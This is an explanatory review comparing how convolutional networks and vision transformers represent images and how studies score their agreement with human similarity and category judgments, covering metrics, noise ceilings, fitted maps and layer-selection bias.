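# Predicting human category judgments from pretrained vision models: transformers and convolutional networks compared

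## Embeddings, two kinds of vision network, and human categories

A pretrained vision model is a neural network that has been trained on a large collection of images and that researchers then use without further training. Given a photograph, the model computes a long list of numbers called the photograph's embedding. Photographs with similar content tend to get similar embeddings, so the distance between two embeddings can measure how alike the photographs are. Psychologists and computer scientists compare these distances with people's judgments of the same photographs, such as which of three objects is the odd one out, how typical a bird a penguin is, or which examples would best teach somebody a new category. They call the degree of agreement human alignment, which here refers only to judgments of images, not to an AI system's goals or values.

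Most of the embeddings come from two kinds of network. A convolutional neural network (CNN) applies the same small filters across the whole image, layer after layer. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and exchanges information between all of them. Some studies report that transformer embeddings match human judgments better than convolutional ones do, while others find no difference or the reverse.

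### A photograph in a ResNet-50

A photograph of a robin, cropped to 224 by 224 pixels, gives a vision network about 150,000 numbers as input, three per pixel for red, green and blue. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet-50, a fifty-layer convolutional network that researchers still use in comparisons with people.

Its basic operation is convolution. A filter is a small grid of weights, 7 by 7 pixels in the first layer. The network slides the filter across the image. At each position, it multiplies the pixels under the filter by the weights and adds up the products. These sums form a feature map, a grid that records how strongly the filter's pattern occurs at each place. Training, rather than a human designer, sets the weights. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2021) note in their review of such networks, *From convolutional neural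 networks to models of higher-level cognition (and back again)*, that early filters typically come to detect oriented edges and coloured blobs, and deep ones come to detect features as specific as faces.

The first layer of ResNet-50 has 64 filters and moves them two pixels at a time, which gives 64 maps of 112 by 112 cells. A pooling step then keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood and shrinks the maps to 56 by 56. Across the four groups of layers that follow, the maps shrink from 56 cells a side to 28, 14 and finally 7, while their number grows from 256 to 2,048. Shortcut connections add the input of each small block of layers to its output, so the block has to learn only a correction to that input. He and colleagues introduced them because, without shortcuts, their 34-layer network made more errors than their 18-layer one.

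The robin is now a 7-by-7 grid with 2,048 numbers in each cell. Average pooling averages the 49 cells into a single list of 2,048 numbers. In the original task, a last layer turns this list into probabilities for the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs with 1.28 million training images. To get an embedding, researchers usually drop that last layer and keep the 2,048 numbers. An earlier layer would give a different embedding, so a study has to specify which layer it used.

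The value of each of those cells depends on a region of the photograph called its receptive field (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017, *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*). Each added layer widens the field by a fixed margin, and each shrinking of the grid multiplies it, so in theory the field soon becomes larger than the photograph. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, a 2021 paper, puts it at 427 pixels for a wider relative of ResNet-50 and at 1,451 for the 152-layer version. But pixels near the centre of the field have more influence, because they affect the cell through many paths and pixels at the edge through very few. Luo and colleagues showed, for simplified networks, that influence falls away from the centre in a bell curve whose width grows only with the square root of the number of layers. The theoretical field grows in proportion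 to that number, so the pixels with substantial influence occupy a shrinking share of it. Information about the robin's beak and its tail therefore combines mainly in the deeper layers, and average pooling then discards where in the grid each feature lay.

### The same photograph in a ViT-B/16

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the transformer, a network design from language processing, to images with as few changes as possible. In the name ViT-B/16, B stands for the "Base" size and 16 is the patch width in pixels.

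The network cuts the photograph into a 14-by-14 grid of 196 patches. It flattens each patch into a list and multiplies the list by a learned matrix to get a vector of 768 numbers. It then adds another learned vector, which encodes the patch's position, to each patch's vector. It also places an extra vector, the class token, at the start of the sequence. This token doesn't correspond to any part of the image. It starts out the same for every photograph and picks up information from the patches as it passes through the network.

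The 197 vectors then pass through twelve layers of attention. The network computes three shorter vectors from each one, a query, a key and a value, each 64 numbers long. To update a given patch, it takes the inner product of that patch's query with the key of every vector in the sequence, divides by 8 (the square root of 64), and converts the results into positive weights that sum to one. The update is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. A patch on the robin's breast can therefore draw heavily on a patch showing the beak, however far apart they are. Each layer runs twelve of these operations, called heads, in parallel, and then passes every vector separately through a small two-layer network.

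After the last layer, the class token's 768 numbers serve as the embedding. Some researchers average the patch vectors instead, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that the two choices classify images about equally well if each is trained with its own learning rate. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, a 2022 study, withheld the class token from layers 1 to 11 of a transformer and concluded that the token gathers global information mostly in the final layer, which works much like a learned version of average pooling. A class token taken from a middle layer may therefore make a poor embedding, even when that layer's patch vectors are informative.

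In practice, the two designs differ in how early they can combine information from distant parts of the image. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, measured how far attention reaches in each transformer layer. Even in the lowest layers, some heads drew on nearby patches and others on the whole image, whereas a ResNet's lower layers can only combine information from nearby pixels. Features from the local heads resembled those of early ResNet layers, and the resemblance declined steadily as heads with a longer reach were added.

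A transformer has to learn this local processing from data. Raghu and colleagues found that large transformers trained only on ImageNet did not learn to attend locally in their early layers and also performed much worse. Dosovitskiy and colleagues had earlier found that transformers trained only on ImageNet were a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of similar size, but overtook them when the training set was far larger. A ViT-B/16 scored 77.9 percent on ImageNet after training on ImageNet alone and 84.2 percent after first training on 300 million images. A comparison of architectures at one dataset size may therefore not hold at another.

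### Architectures and training methods

A network's architecture is how its units are connected, and its training objective is the measure that its weights are adjusted to improve. Model names often mix the two, which causes much confusion about how transformers compare with people.

ConvNeXt is a convolutional architecture. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) started from ResNet-50 and changed it step by step to resemble a Swin Transformer, a vision transformer that restricts attention to local windows, but they did not add attention. They split the image into small patches at the input, widened the filters to 7 by 7, applied each filter to a single feature map, and removed some of the operations between layers. ImageNet accuracy rose from 76.1 to 81.4 percent, passing that of the comparable Swin Transformer. About half of the gain, 2.7 points, came before any change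 to the architecture, from a newer training recipe with more passes through the data and heavier distortion of the training images. A study that compares an old ResNet with a recent transformer is therefore partly comparing their training recipes.

The main training objectives are these:

- Supervised classification trains the network to give a high probability to the label that people have attached to each image.
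- Caption matching trains an image network and a text network together, so that an image's embedding lies close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions.
- Contrastive learning on images alone makes the embeddings of two altered versions of one image similar and those of different images dissimilar.
- Self-distillation trains a "student" network to reproduce the output that a "teacher", a running average of the student's own past weights, gives for a different crop of the same image.
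- Masked prediction hides part of an image and trains the network to fill it in from the rest.

CLIP is the best-known case of caption matching. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) used it to train five ResNets and three vision transformers. "A CLIP model" therefore refers to a training objective and a dataset, but not to a particular architecture. The CLIP ResNets are not purely convolutional, because they use an attention layer in place of the final average pooling.

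Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) presented DINO, a form of self-distillation, in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*. In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) combined DINO with masked prediction and scaled it up. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with about seven billion parameters (adjustable weights), then used it as the teacher for a set of smaller networks, including both vision transformers and ConvNeXts.

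| Training method | Networks trained with it | Labels or text | Main training set | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | ResNets and vision transformers | Captions | 400 million image–caption pairs | Radford and colleagues |
| DINOv2 | Vision transformers | None | 142 million images | Oquab and colleagues |
| DINOv3 | Vision transformers and ConvNeXts | None | 1,689 million images | Siméoni and colleagues |

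The DINOv3 family is useful for comparing architectures because it includes a ViT-B/16 with 86 million parameters and a ConvNeXt-Base with 89 million, both distilled from the same large model. Both remain in use as general-purpose baselines, for example in *UltraBench 2* (2026), a benchmark for ultrasound images. The comparison is still imperfect because the teacher is a transformer, so the ConvNeXt was trained to match a transformer's outputs. The ConvNeXt also has no class token, so its embedding has to come from pooling.

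### How people categorise

Early psychological theories held that people learn a rule or definition for each category. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images*, recount how Eleanor Rosch and her collaborators undermined that view in the 1970s by arguing that natural categories lack defining features and that their members share a looser family resemblance. Membership is also graded. Most people would call a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin is. These differences matter in teaching. Qiu, Leong and LaTourrette (2026), in *What Makes a Good Example?*, point out that someone explaining birds to a child might pick robins and sparrows to represent the category, or penguins and ostriches to show its range.

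To model such judgments, psychologists place objects in a psychological space, where each object is a point and nearby points are objects that people find similar. They have traditionally built these spaces with multidimensional scaling, which searches for an arrangement of points that fits people's similarity judgments for pairs of objects. As Battleday and colleagues explain in their 2021 review, this method is limited because the number of pairs grows rapidly with the number of objects (10,000 photographs make almost 50 million pairs) and because placing a new photograph requires new judgments. For decades, therefore, most experiments on categorisation used simple artificial figures that vary in a few obvious features.

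There are two main theories of how people use the space to categorize objects. According to prototype theory, people store a summary of each category, roughly the average of its members, and judge a new object by its closeness to that summary. According to exemplar theory, they remember individual members and judge a new object by its summed similarity to all of them. Both theories can explain why a robin is a good example of a bird, since it lies near the average and resembles many remembered birds. A penguin is far from the average bird, but an exemplar model can still classify it firmly as a bird if the person remembers many other penguins. Exemplar models can fit category boundaries of almost any shape, and laboratory results with artificial figures have largely favoured them.

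Both theories need only similarities between points, and a vision model can represent any photograph as a point. The networks were trained to name classes or match images to captions, not to reproduce human similarity judgments, so whether their points resemble those in a person's psychological space has to be tested.

### The two questions

Researchers want to know how well embeddings predict human judgments, partly for theoretical reasons. A theory of categorisation that starts from an embedding is image-computable, meaning that it predicts a judgment from raw pixels without an experimenter first describing the stimulus by hand. Researchers can therefore test it on the kind of scene in which people acquired their categories. Battleday and colleagues add that a network trained on very many natural images is more likely than a hand-built description to approximate a person's experience with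 a kind of object.

Comparing embeddings with human judgments also has a practical use, because embeddings already sort more images than anyone could check. Oquab and colleagues assembled the training set for DINOv2 by computing embeddings for a pool of 1.2 billion web images and selecting those closest to images in trusted collections. They measured closeness by cosine similarity (the inner product of two embeddings after each is scaled to length one). Where this measure differs from people's judgments of similarity, such a system will group or select images in ways its users do not expect. Comparing the two on the same images can find these differences in advance.

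The other question is whether architecture explains why one model predicts human judgments better than another. If attention itself brought embeddings closer to human judgments, that would suggest that relating distant parts of an object early on matters for how people see categories. If the training images or the objective were the cause, that would instead suggest that experience matters, and a convolutional network with the right training should do as well. Qiu and colleagues report the advantage for transformers from a comparison of one ResNet-50 and one ViT-B/16, both pretrained on ImageNet. The two networks differ in pooling and embedding length as well as attention, so this comparison alone cannot show that attention is the cause.

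## How agreement with people is scored

To score how well a network matches people, researchers choose images and a task for people to do with them. They then take embeddings of the same images from a layer of the network, compute the similarities between them, and compare these with the human answers. Each step involves choices, some of which can change which of two networks scores higher.

### Choosing the images and the task

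People can report how similar images look by rating pairs, for example from 1 (most dissimilar) to 9 (most similar). They can also arrange images on a screen so that the distances between them reflect how alike they look, or pick the odd one out of three images. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) note in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* that the odd-one-out task does not require people to interpret a rating scale the same way. Someone who rarely gives a rating above 5 can still pick the same image as someone who uses the whole scale.

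In other tasks, people rate how typical an item is of its category, sort items into categories, or label each image in a morph continuum, a series that changes in small steps from one endpoint to another.

The more images a study includes, the fewer judgments it can collect for each pair. *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (Sanders, Dickson and colleagues, 2025) used human similarity ratings for the 64,620 pairs formed by 360 photographs of rocks, and most pairs had only one or two ratings. Across individual pairs, the models' similarities correlated only modestly with the human ones, probably because one or two ratings give a noisy estimate. When the researchers averaged the pairs into similarities between 30 types of rock, most models' similarities correlated strongly with the human ones. Correlations from studies that average their data differently are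 therefore not comparable.

### Choosing a layer and a pooling method

Studies usually take a network's features from the penultimate layer, the last one before the final output. This usually means the averaged features of a ResNet and the class token of a transformer, as in the study by Sanders and colleagues. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, used the penultimate layer for all 162 of their networks, including 99 convolutional networks and 51 transformers. They reasoned that it is closest to the network's output and combines conceptual information with fine visual detail. They also repeated an analysis at three earlier depths to check that the result did not depend on this choice.

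Another candidate is the logit layer, which holds the raw category scores before the network converts them into probabilities. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that the logits matched human similarity judgments better than the penultimate layer in networks trained with the standard classification objective, but the penultimate layer was often better with other objectives. The best depth also depends on the task. In earlier studies that they cite, intermediate layers best matched people's judgments of how different a distorted picture looks from the original, but the final layers did best on their own odd-one-out data.

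### Measuring similarity between embeddings

Most studies use cosine similarity. For two embeddings x and y,

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

where x · y is the inner product (multiply matching numbers and add up the results) and ‖x‖ is the length of x. The value is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The corresponding dissimilarity is 1 − cos(x, y).

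Cosine similarity does not depend on the lengths of the embeddings, but the inner product and Euclidean (straight-line) distance do, so they can rank the same pairs differently. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that cosine similarity nearly always predicted odd-one-out choices at least as well as the inner product. If researchers first scale every embedding to length one, the squared Euclidean distance equals 2(1 − cos), so Euclidean distance and cosine similarity give the same ranking.

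Similarities also make different networks comparable. The fifth number in a ResNet-50 embedding doesn't correspond to the fifth number in a ViT-B/16 embedding, and the two embeddings differ in length. But a table of similarities between the same images has the same size for both networks, and Mahner and colleagues point out that rotating a network's embeddings leaves the table unchanged.

Typical cosine similarities can still differ between networks. A ResNet-50 sets negative feature values to zero before averaging them, so its cosine similarities are never negative, while a transformer's can be. This difference does not affect a score that uses only the order of the pairs.

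### Correlating two tables of dissimilarities

*Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2021) describes representational similarity analysis (RSA) in three steps. First, researchers compute the dissimilarity of every pair of images, separately for people and for each model, and enter the values in a dissimilarity matrix, a table with one row and one column per image. Second, they correlate each model's matrix with the human one. Third, they test whether one model's correlation is reliably higher than another's.

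The matrix is symmetric, so for n images researchers use only the n(n − 1)/2 entries above the diagonal. They leave out the diagonal, which holds each image's dissimilarity to itself, because those entries are zero for people and for every model and would inflate every score.

A common choice is Spearman's correlation, which replaces each dissimilarity with its rank. If there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 ΣD² / (m(m² − 1))

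where m is the number of pairs and D is the difference between a pair's two ranks. A value of 1 means that the model and people put all the pairs in the same order.

Suppose a network gives three images the embeddings (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), and people's dissimilarities for the three pairs are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.9.

| Pair | Cosine | Model dissimilarity | Model rank | Human dissimilarity | Human rank |
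|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.3 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 1.0 | 3 | 0.9 | 3 |

The rank differences are −1, 1 and 0, so ΣD² is 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. Pearson's correlation, which uses the dissimilarities themselves, is 0.93 for the same numbers, because images 1 and 3 are much further apart than the other pairs in both the model and the human data. Schütt and colleagues advise choosing the measure by what the model is meant to predict. Pearson's correlation assumes that model and human dissimilarities are related by a straight line, whereas Spearman's assumes only that they rise together.

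### Odd-one-out accuracy

For a triplet of images, researchers find the pair with the highest cosine similarity, and the remaining image is the model's odd one out. The score is

accuracy = (triplets in which the model's odd one out is the one the person picked) / (all triplets)

Random guessing would get one third of triplets right. In the example, images 1 and 2 have the highest cosine similarity, 0.8, so the model's odd one out is image 3. People's smallest dissimilarity is between images 2 and 3, so a person who answered accordingly would pick image 1. The model gets this triplet wrong even though its rank correlation with people is 0.5.

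Accuracy treats a near tie and a clear case alike. To take the difference into account, researchers can turn the similarities into probabilities. If s(1,2) is the similarity of images 1 and 2, the probability that image 3 is the odd one out is

P(3) = exp(s(1,2)/T) / [exp(s(1,2)/T) + exp(s(1,3)/T) + exp(s(2,3)/T)]

A lower temperature T puts more of the predicted probability on the most probable answer. With T = 1, image 3 in the example has a probability of 44 percent, image 1 has 36 percent and image 2 has 20 percent. With T = 0.1, image 3 has 88 percent. The most probable answer is the same at any temperature, so T doesn't affect accuracy.

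### Scoring category judgments

A prototype model represents a category A by the average of its members' embeddings:

p(A) = (1/n) Σ a, summed over the n members a of A

An item's prototypicality is its closeness to this average, for example cos(x, p(A)), and researchers can correlate it with people's typicality ratings. To predict which category people will choose, they can convert distances to the averages into probabilities:

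P(A|x) = exp(−c d(x, p(A))) / Σ exp(−c d(x, p(K))), summed over all categories K

Here d is distance and c is a sensitivity parameter. A larger c makes similarity fall off faster with distance.

The best-known exemplar model, the generalized context model, uses the distance to every stored item instead:

P(A|x) = Σ exp(−c d(x, a)) over items a in A / Σ exp(−c d(x, i)) over all stored items i

Suppose image 1 from the example is the only stored member of category A and image 3 is the only stored member of category B. Image 2 lies 0.63 from image 1 and 0.89 from image 3. With c = 1, the model predicts that 57 percent of people will put image 2 in A, and with c = 5 it predicts 79 percent. The embeddings are the same in both cases, so a study that fits c to human choices tests the embedding and the fitted value together.

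Sanders and colleagues added two more parameters. One is an exponent on each category's summed similarity, which makes responses more or less decisive, and the other is the share of responses that are pure guesses. They fitted all three parameters to 1,200 response proportions, one for each combination of 120 rocks and 10 categories. Three parameters can't adjust that many proportions individually, so the fit must depend mostly on the embedding.

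For a morph continuum, researchers usually fit a logistic psychometric function, an S-shaped curve that gives the probability of choosing category B at step s:

P(B|s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(s − s₀)))

The slope k describes how abruptly people switch from one label to the other. The point of subjective equality, s₀, is the step at which both labels are equally likely. Researchers can fit the same curve to a model's predicted choices and compare its k and s₀ with those for people. If s₀ is 4.5 for people and 6 for the model on a scale from 0 to 10, most people label the image at step 5 as B, while the model's more probable label is A.

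The point of subjective equality is often easier to compare than the slope. If an exemplar model stores one item per category, this point lies where the morph is equally far from both items, whatever the value of c. But the slope grows with c, so a good match in slope may only reflect a well-chosen value of c.

### Chance and the noise ceiling

For correlations, the chance level is usually zero. Researchers can shuffle the image labels of one matrix many times and count how often the shuffled matrix correlates as strongly as the real one. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) used this kind of permutation test with cosine distances and Spearman's correlation.

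Schütt and colleagues warn that beating chance is easy. Physically very similar images tend to be similar in almost any representation, so even very different representations usually correlate positively. A significant correlation shows that a model and people share some information about the images, but it is weak evidence for that model in particular. It is more useful to compare the model's score with those of other models and with the best score any model could reach.

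That best score, called the noise ceiling, is below a perfect score because people disagree with one another. For odd-one-out judgments on THINGS, a large collection of object photographs, Muttenthaler and colleagues report a ceiling of 67.22 percent. A model that scores 50 percent is about halfway from chance to the ceiling. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) used data from 30 people who had judged the same 1,000 triplets. The most common answer among the others correctly predicted each person's answer 67.8 percent of the time.

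RSA studies usually give the ceiling as a range. For the lower bound, researchers correlate each person's matrix with the average of everyone else's. For the upper bound, they include the person in the average. The true ceiling should lie in between, because noise in the average of the others makes the first correlation too low, and including the person's own matrix makes the second too high.

The upper bound can be misleadingly high when the data are noisy. *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026) shows that with n people and pure noise, the upper bound approaches 1/√n, which is 0.22 for 20 people. In that study's brain recordings, the upper bound averaged 0.128 before an image appeared, when there was nothing to predict, while the lower bound was 0.000. The study therefore measured its models against the lower bound. It also tried dividing a model's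 correlation by the square root of the human data's reliability, which estimates the correlation with noise-free data and needs no ceiling.

The leave-one-out method also works for category judgments. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) predicted each person's category probabilities for an image from the average of the other people's. But a ceiling applies only to the judgments used to compute it. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) computed a separate ceiling for each level of abstraction at which people had compared images.

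A model can agree with the average of several people's ratings better than those people agree with each other. *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment* (Ogg, Bose and colleagues, 2026) compared eight people's ratings of word pairs with ratings by language models. The median correlation between two people's ratings was 0.504, while the ratings of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini correlated at 0.776 with the eight people's average ratings. Comparing the two figures is not fair, because the average contains less noise than any one person's ratings.

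The remaining uncertainty comes from the sample of people and the sample of images. A difference between two networks that appears with one set of photographs may disappear with another, even if the same people judge both. Schütt and colleagues estimate this uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing repeated samples from the data and recalculating the score each time. Resampling people and images together counts the measurement noise three times. They correct for this by combining three estimates:

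corrected variance = 2(variance from resampling people + variance from resampling images) − variance from resampling both

Many comparisons of models resample only people, so their results hold for new people who see the same images, but not necessarily for new images.

### Fitting a linear map

The scores so far use the embeddings unchanged. Many studies first multiply every embedding by a matrix W, fitted so that the resulting similarities predict human judgments as well as possible. W can stretch, shrink, rotate and mix the dimensions of the embedding.

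One such map doubles the second number of each embedding in the example. The embeddings become (1, 0), (0.8, 1.2) and (0, 2), and the cosines become 0.55 for images 1 and 2, 0.83 for images 2 and 3, and 0 for images 1 and 3. Image 1 is now the odd one out, as it is for people, and Spearman's correlation rises from 0.5 to 1.

Without a fitted map, the score measures whether distances in the embedding match those in people's judgments. With one, it measures whether the embedding contains the information needed to predict the judgments, even if its original distances overweight or underweight that information. The difference matters, according to Sanders and colleagues, because people and a model may rely on the same dimensions, such as lightness and grain size, but weight them differently, and the correlation between their matrices may then be low.

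Fitting a map before scoring can reverse a ranking. In Muttenthaler and colleagues' results, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels predicted 50.89 percent of odd-one-out choices without a fitted map, while CLIP's ViT-L/14 predicted 46.71 percent. With a fitted map, the transformer led by 60.64 to 55.97 percent. These networks also differ in training data and objective, so the reversal does not show the effect of architecture. Still, a claim that the transformer matches people better is incomplete without stating whether the researchers fitted a map.

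A fitted map needs to be tested on images that weren't used to fit it. Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted each map to about 433,000 triplets, which is fewer than the number of entries in W: about 590,000 for a 768-number embedding and about 4.2 million for a 2,048-number embedding. A map with that many entries could memorise human answers without learning anything general. They reduced this risk by penalising large entries and holding out images.

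Muttenthaler and colleagues divided the objects into two groups, two thirds for fitting the map and one third for testing it, and discarded every triplet that mixed the groups. Holding out triplets alone would not be enough, because a new triplet may consist of familiar images, and the map could have learned where people place those images. Splitting the objects leaves only about 30 percent of the triplets for fitting and 4 percent for testing.

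Even an indirect leak of test data may raise the score. In another analysis, the same researchers fitted embeddings to human similarity dimensions estimated from judgments of all the images, including the test images. Accuracy was slightly higher than with the strictly separated map, and they suspect the leak was the reason.

Scoring on held-out images prevents memorisation, but the best-scoring network may still not be the one most like people. To test this by simulation, Avitan and Golan fitted 20 vision models to human odd-one-out judgments, used one of them to generate artificial answers with a realistic amount of disagreement, and then fitted all 20 models to those answers. The model that generated the answers should have scored highest, but it did so less than 80 percent of the time, even with millions of triplets. The errors consistently favoured some models over others, and the researchers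 linked them mainly to how much the fitting had changed the models' distances and to how many dimensions the fitted embeddings effectively used.

Fitted predictions of brain activity have a related problem. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) found that in almost all the visual brain regions it studied, the best models predicted a person's activity at least as well as another person's brain did, so the measure could no longer separate the leading models. A small lead in a fitted score is therefore weak evidence for one architecture over another. A lead in an unfitted score is harder to produce by chance, but it may reflect only how the dimensions are weighted.

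### How these choices can favour one architecture

Some studies score every layer and report the best score. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues, 2026) follows this common practice in comparing language models with brain scans. Scoring every layer is useful because the most human-like layer may be at different depths in different networks. But the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high, and this bias grows with the number of layers.

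Scoring a network by its best layer favours networks with more layers. If every layer matched people equally well and each measured correlation had an independent random error of about 0.02, the correlation for the best of 12 layers would be about 0.033 too high on average, and for the best of 50 about 0.045 too high. The real bias is smaller because neighbouring layers tend to share their errors.

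The solution is to choose the layer on one part of the data and score it on another. In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) scored each participant's judgments with the layer that best predicted the other participants' judgments. The layer was therefore chosen and scored on different people but the same images. Schütt and colleagues' method treats the layers as a set of candidate matrices, picks one using some of the people and images, and tests it on different people and different images.

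Selecting the layer on the test data can be reasonable when it works against the researcher's own hypothesis. Fukiage (2026), in *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*, compared image generators with 12 vision and multimodal encoders as predictors of how natural people find altered images. To favour the encoders, Fukiage picked the layer of each one that correlated best with the human ratings, but the best generators still scored higher. The same procedure would be misleading when comparing two encoders with different numbers of layers.

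Always using the last layer avoids this selection bias, but that layer's function varies between networks. In one it feeds a classifier, and in another it produces embeddings to match with captions. If the training objective changes which layer is most human-like, as Muttenthaler and colleagues found, a network can score lower because of its training, and the difference can be mistaken for an effect of architecture. Reporting scores for both the last layer and a properly selected one would show whether the ranking depends on the choice of layer.

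Pooling raises a similar problem. Comparing a ResNet's averaged features with a transformer's class token changes the pooling method as well as the architecture. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) examined transformers with register tokens, extra vectors that, like the class token, do not correspond to any part of the image. In the two smaller models, a class token computed from the patches alone was almost the same as the normal one. In larger models the two differed more, and in the largest the registers reproduced the normal class token more closely than the patches did. Replacing the class token with averaged patches could therefore matter much more in a large transformer than in a small one.

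*Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026) compared four versions of the embedding from a DINOv2 and a CLIP transformer as predictors of EEG, electrical activity recorded from the scalp. The versions were the class token, the average of the patches, both together, and the class token with every patch kept separate. The last version predicted the recordings best, but it also contains far more numbers than the others, which may explain some of its advantage. Fukiage used averaged distances between corresponding patches for DINOv2 and DINOv3 but whole-image vectors for the other encoders. Comparing corresponding patches works well for two versions of the same photograph but much less well for two photographs of different birds, because the beak may be in a different place.

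The choice of images can hide real differences between architectures. Suppose a study uses 40 images, 10 from each of four categories, and people find every pair within a category more similar than any pair across categories. A model that assigned one dissimilarity to all pairs within a category and a larger one to all other pairs would have a Spearman correlation of about 0.73 with people's judgments, without distinguishing between images in the same category, such as a robin and a penguin.

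Ogg and colleagues' data contain a real example of this. They compared AlexNet, an early convolutional network, with a model of human similarity judgments on 55 objects that included people, animals, natural things and man-made things. The correlation across all pairs was 0.372. It was only 0.080 within categories and 0.060 between categories, and neither was statistically significant. Most of the overall agreement came from the difference between same-category and different-category pairs. With more natural photographs of the same objects, the correlation within categories was 0.316, so the network captured some finer similarities in those images.

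Obvious triplets have the same effect. Muttenthaler and colleagues built triplets with two images from one broad class, such as vehicles, and a third from another. Networks' accuracy on these triplets had a correlation of 0.70 with their ImageNet accuracy, but the correlation was only 0.099 for the human odd-one-out judgments. A study built from obvious triplets would mostly give good classifiers high scores, and its transformers would appear more human-like if they happened to classify better than its convolutional networks. Random sampling does not always prevent the problem either. On randomly generated frontal faces, Guo and colleagues found no significant difference between six networks with the same architecture but different training, although images designed to make the networks disagree did separate them.

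## Similarity judgments over thousands of images

*Evaluating (and Improving) the Correspondence Between Deep Neural Networks and Human Representations* (Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths, 2018) was an early and detailed comparison of embeddings with human similarity judgments. The researchers gathered six sets of 120 photographs: animals, automobiles, fruits, furniture, vegetables and a mixed set. More than 1,200 people rated the similarity of pairs within each set from 0 to 10, with ten ratings for each of the set's 7,140 pairs. The researchers averaged the ratings for each pair and compared them with inner products between embeddings from four convolutional networks trained to classify ImageNet: AlexNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet.

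The four networks performed similarly, though VGG, a plain stack of small filters, did slightly better than the others. The table shows how much of the variance (R²) in people's average ratings VGG explained, with and without a fitted map.

| Image set | Reliability of the human ratings | Unmodified | Reweighted, tested on new images | Reweighted, tested on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
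| Automobiles | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Mixed | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Fruits | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Vegetables | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Furniture | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.67 |

The map was a simple one. It gave each of VGG's 4,096 features a single weight, so that the similarity of images i and j became

s(i,j) = Σ wₖ fᵢₖ fⱼₖ, summed over all features k

where fᵢₖ is the value of feature k for image i. Such a map can make a feature count for more or less, but it can't mix features. It still improved the fit greatly when the test pairs were new but the images in them were not. For furniture, the reweighted embeddings even scored slightly above the reliability of the ratings. When the researchers kept every test image out of the fitting, the furniture score fell from 0.67 to 0.35, so only about a third of the gain carried over to new photographs. The weights were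 also specific to their image set. According to the 2017 preprint of the study, weights fitted to fruits did not work well for animals.

To find out what the unmodified embeddings lacked, Peterson and colleagues used multidimensional scaling to place the animal photographs on a plane and hierarchical clustering to group them into a tree. People's ratings produced well-separated clusters and a tree that resembled a taxonomy. VGG's embeddings produced neither, although they explained more than half of the variance in the ratings. Reweighting the embeddings restored most of this structure.

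All four classifiers were convolutional, so the study couldn't compare them with transformers, but it gave an early sign that the training objective matters. A fifth network, BiGAN, was trained to generate ImageNet images rather than classify them. Its embeddings predicted the ratings less well than the classifiers' embeddings did, and even less well than hand-designed edge and texture features.

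### Shepard's law

In *Evidence for Shepard's Law in the Representational Spaces of Deep Vision Models*, Carstensen, Frankland and Favila (2025) used the same photographs and ratings to test a more specific prediction, that distances between embeddings follow the pattern the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed for psychological distances in 1987. Shepard proposed that people generalise less from one stimulus to another as the distance between them in psychological space grows, and that the decline is smooth, steep at first and then flatter.

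They computed cosine distances for 26 networks, including VGGs, ResNets, vision transformers and models from the CLIP, DINO and DINOv2 families. For each network and image set, they sorted the pairs into 100 bins by distance and averaged the human ratings in each bin. They then fitted a straight line and three curves to these averages. The curves included an exponential, a·exp(−bx) + c, and a Gaussian, a·exp(−bx²) + c, where x is the distance. The curves consistently fitted better than the line, and the Gaussian fitted best, with an R² of 0.86. *Deep Vision Models Follow Shepard's Universal Law of Generalization*, a longer paper by Carstensen, Favila and Frankland on 24 models, reports 0.85 for the Gaussian and 0.68 for the line. Distances between raw pixels did not reliably produce such a curve.

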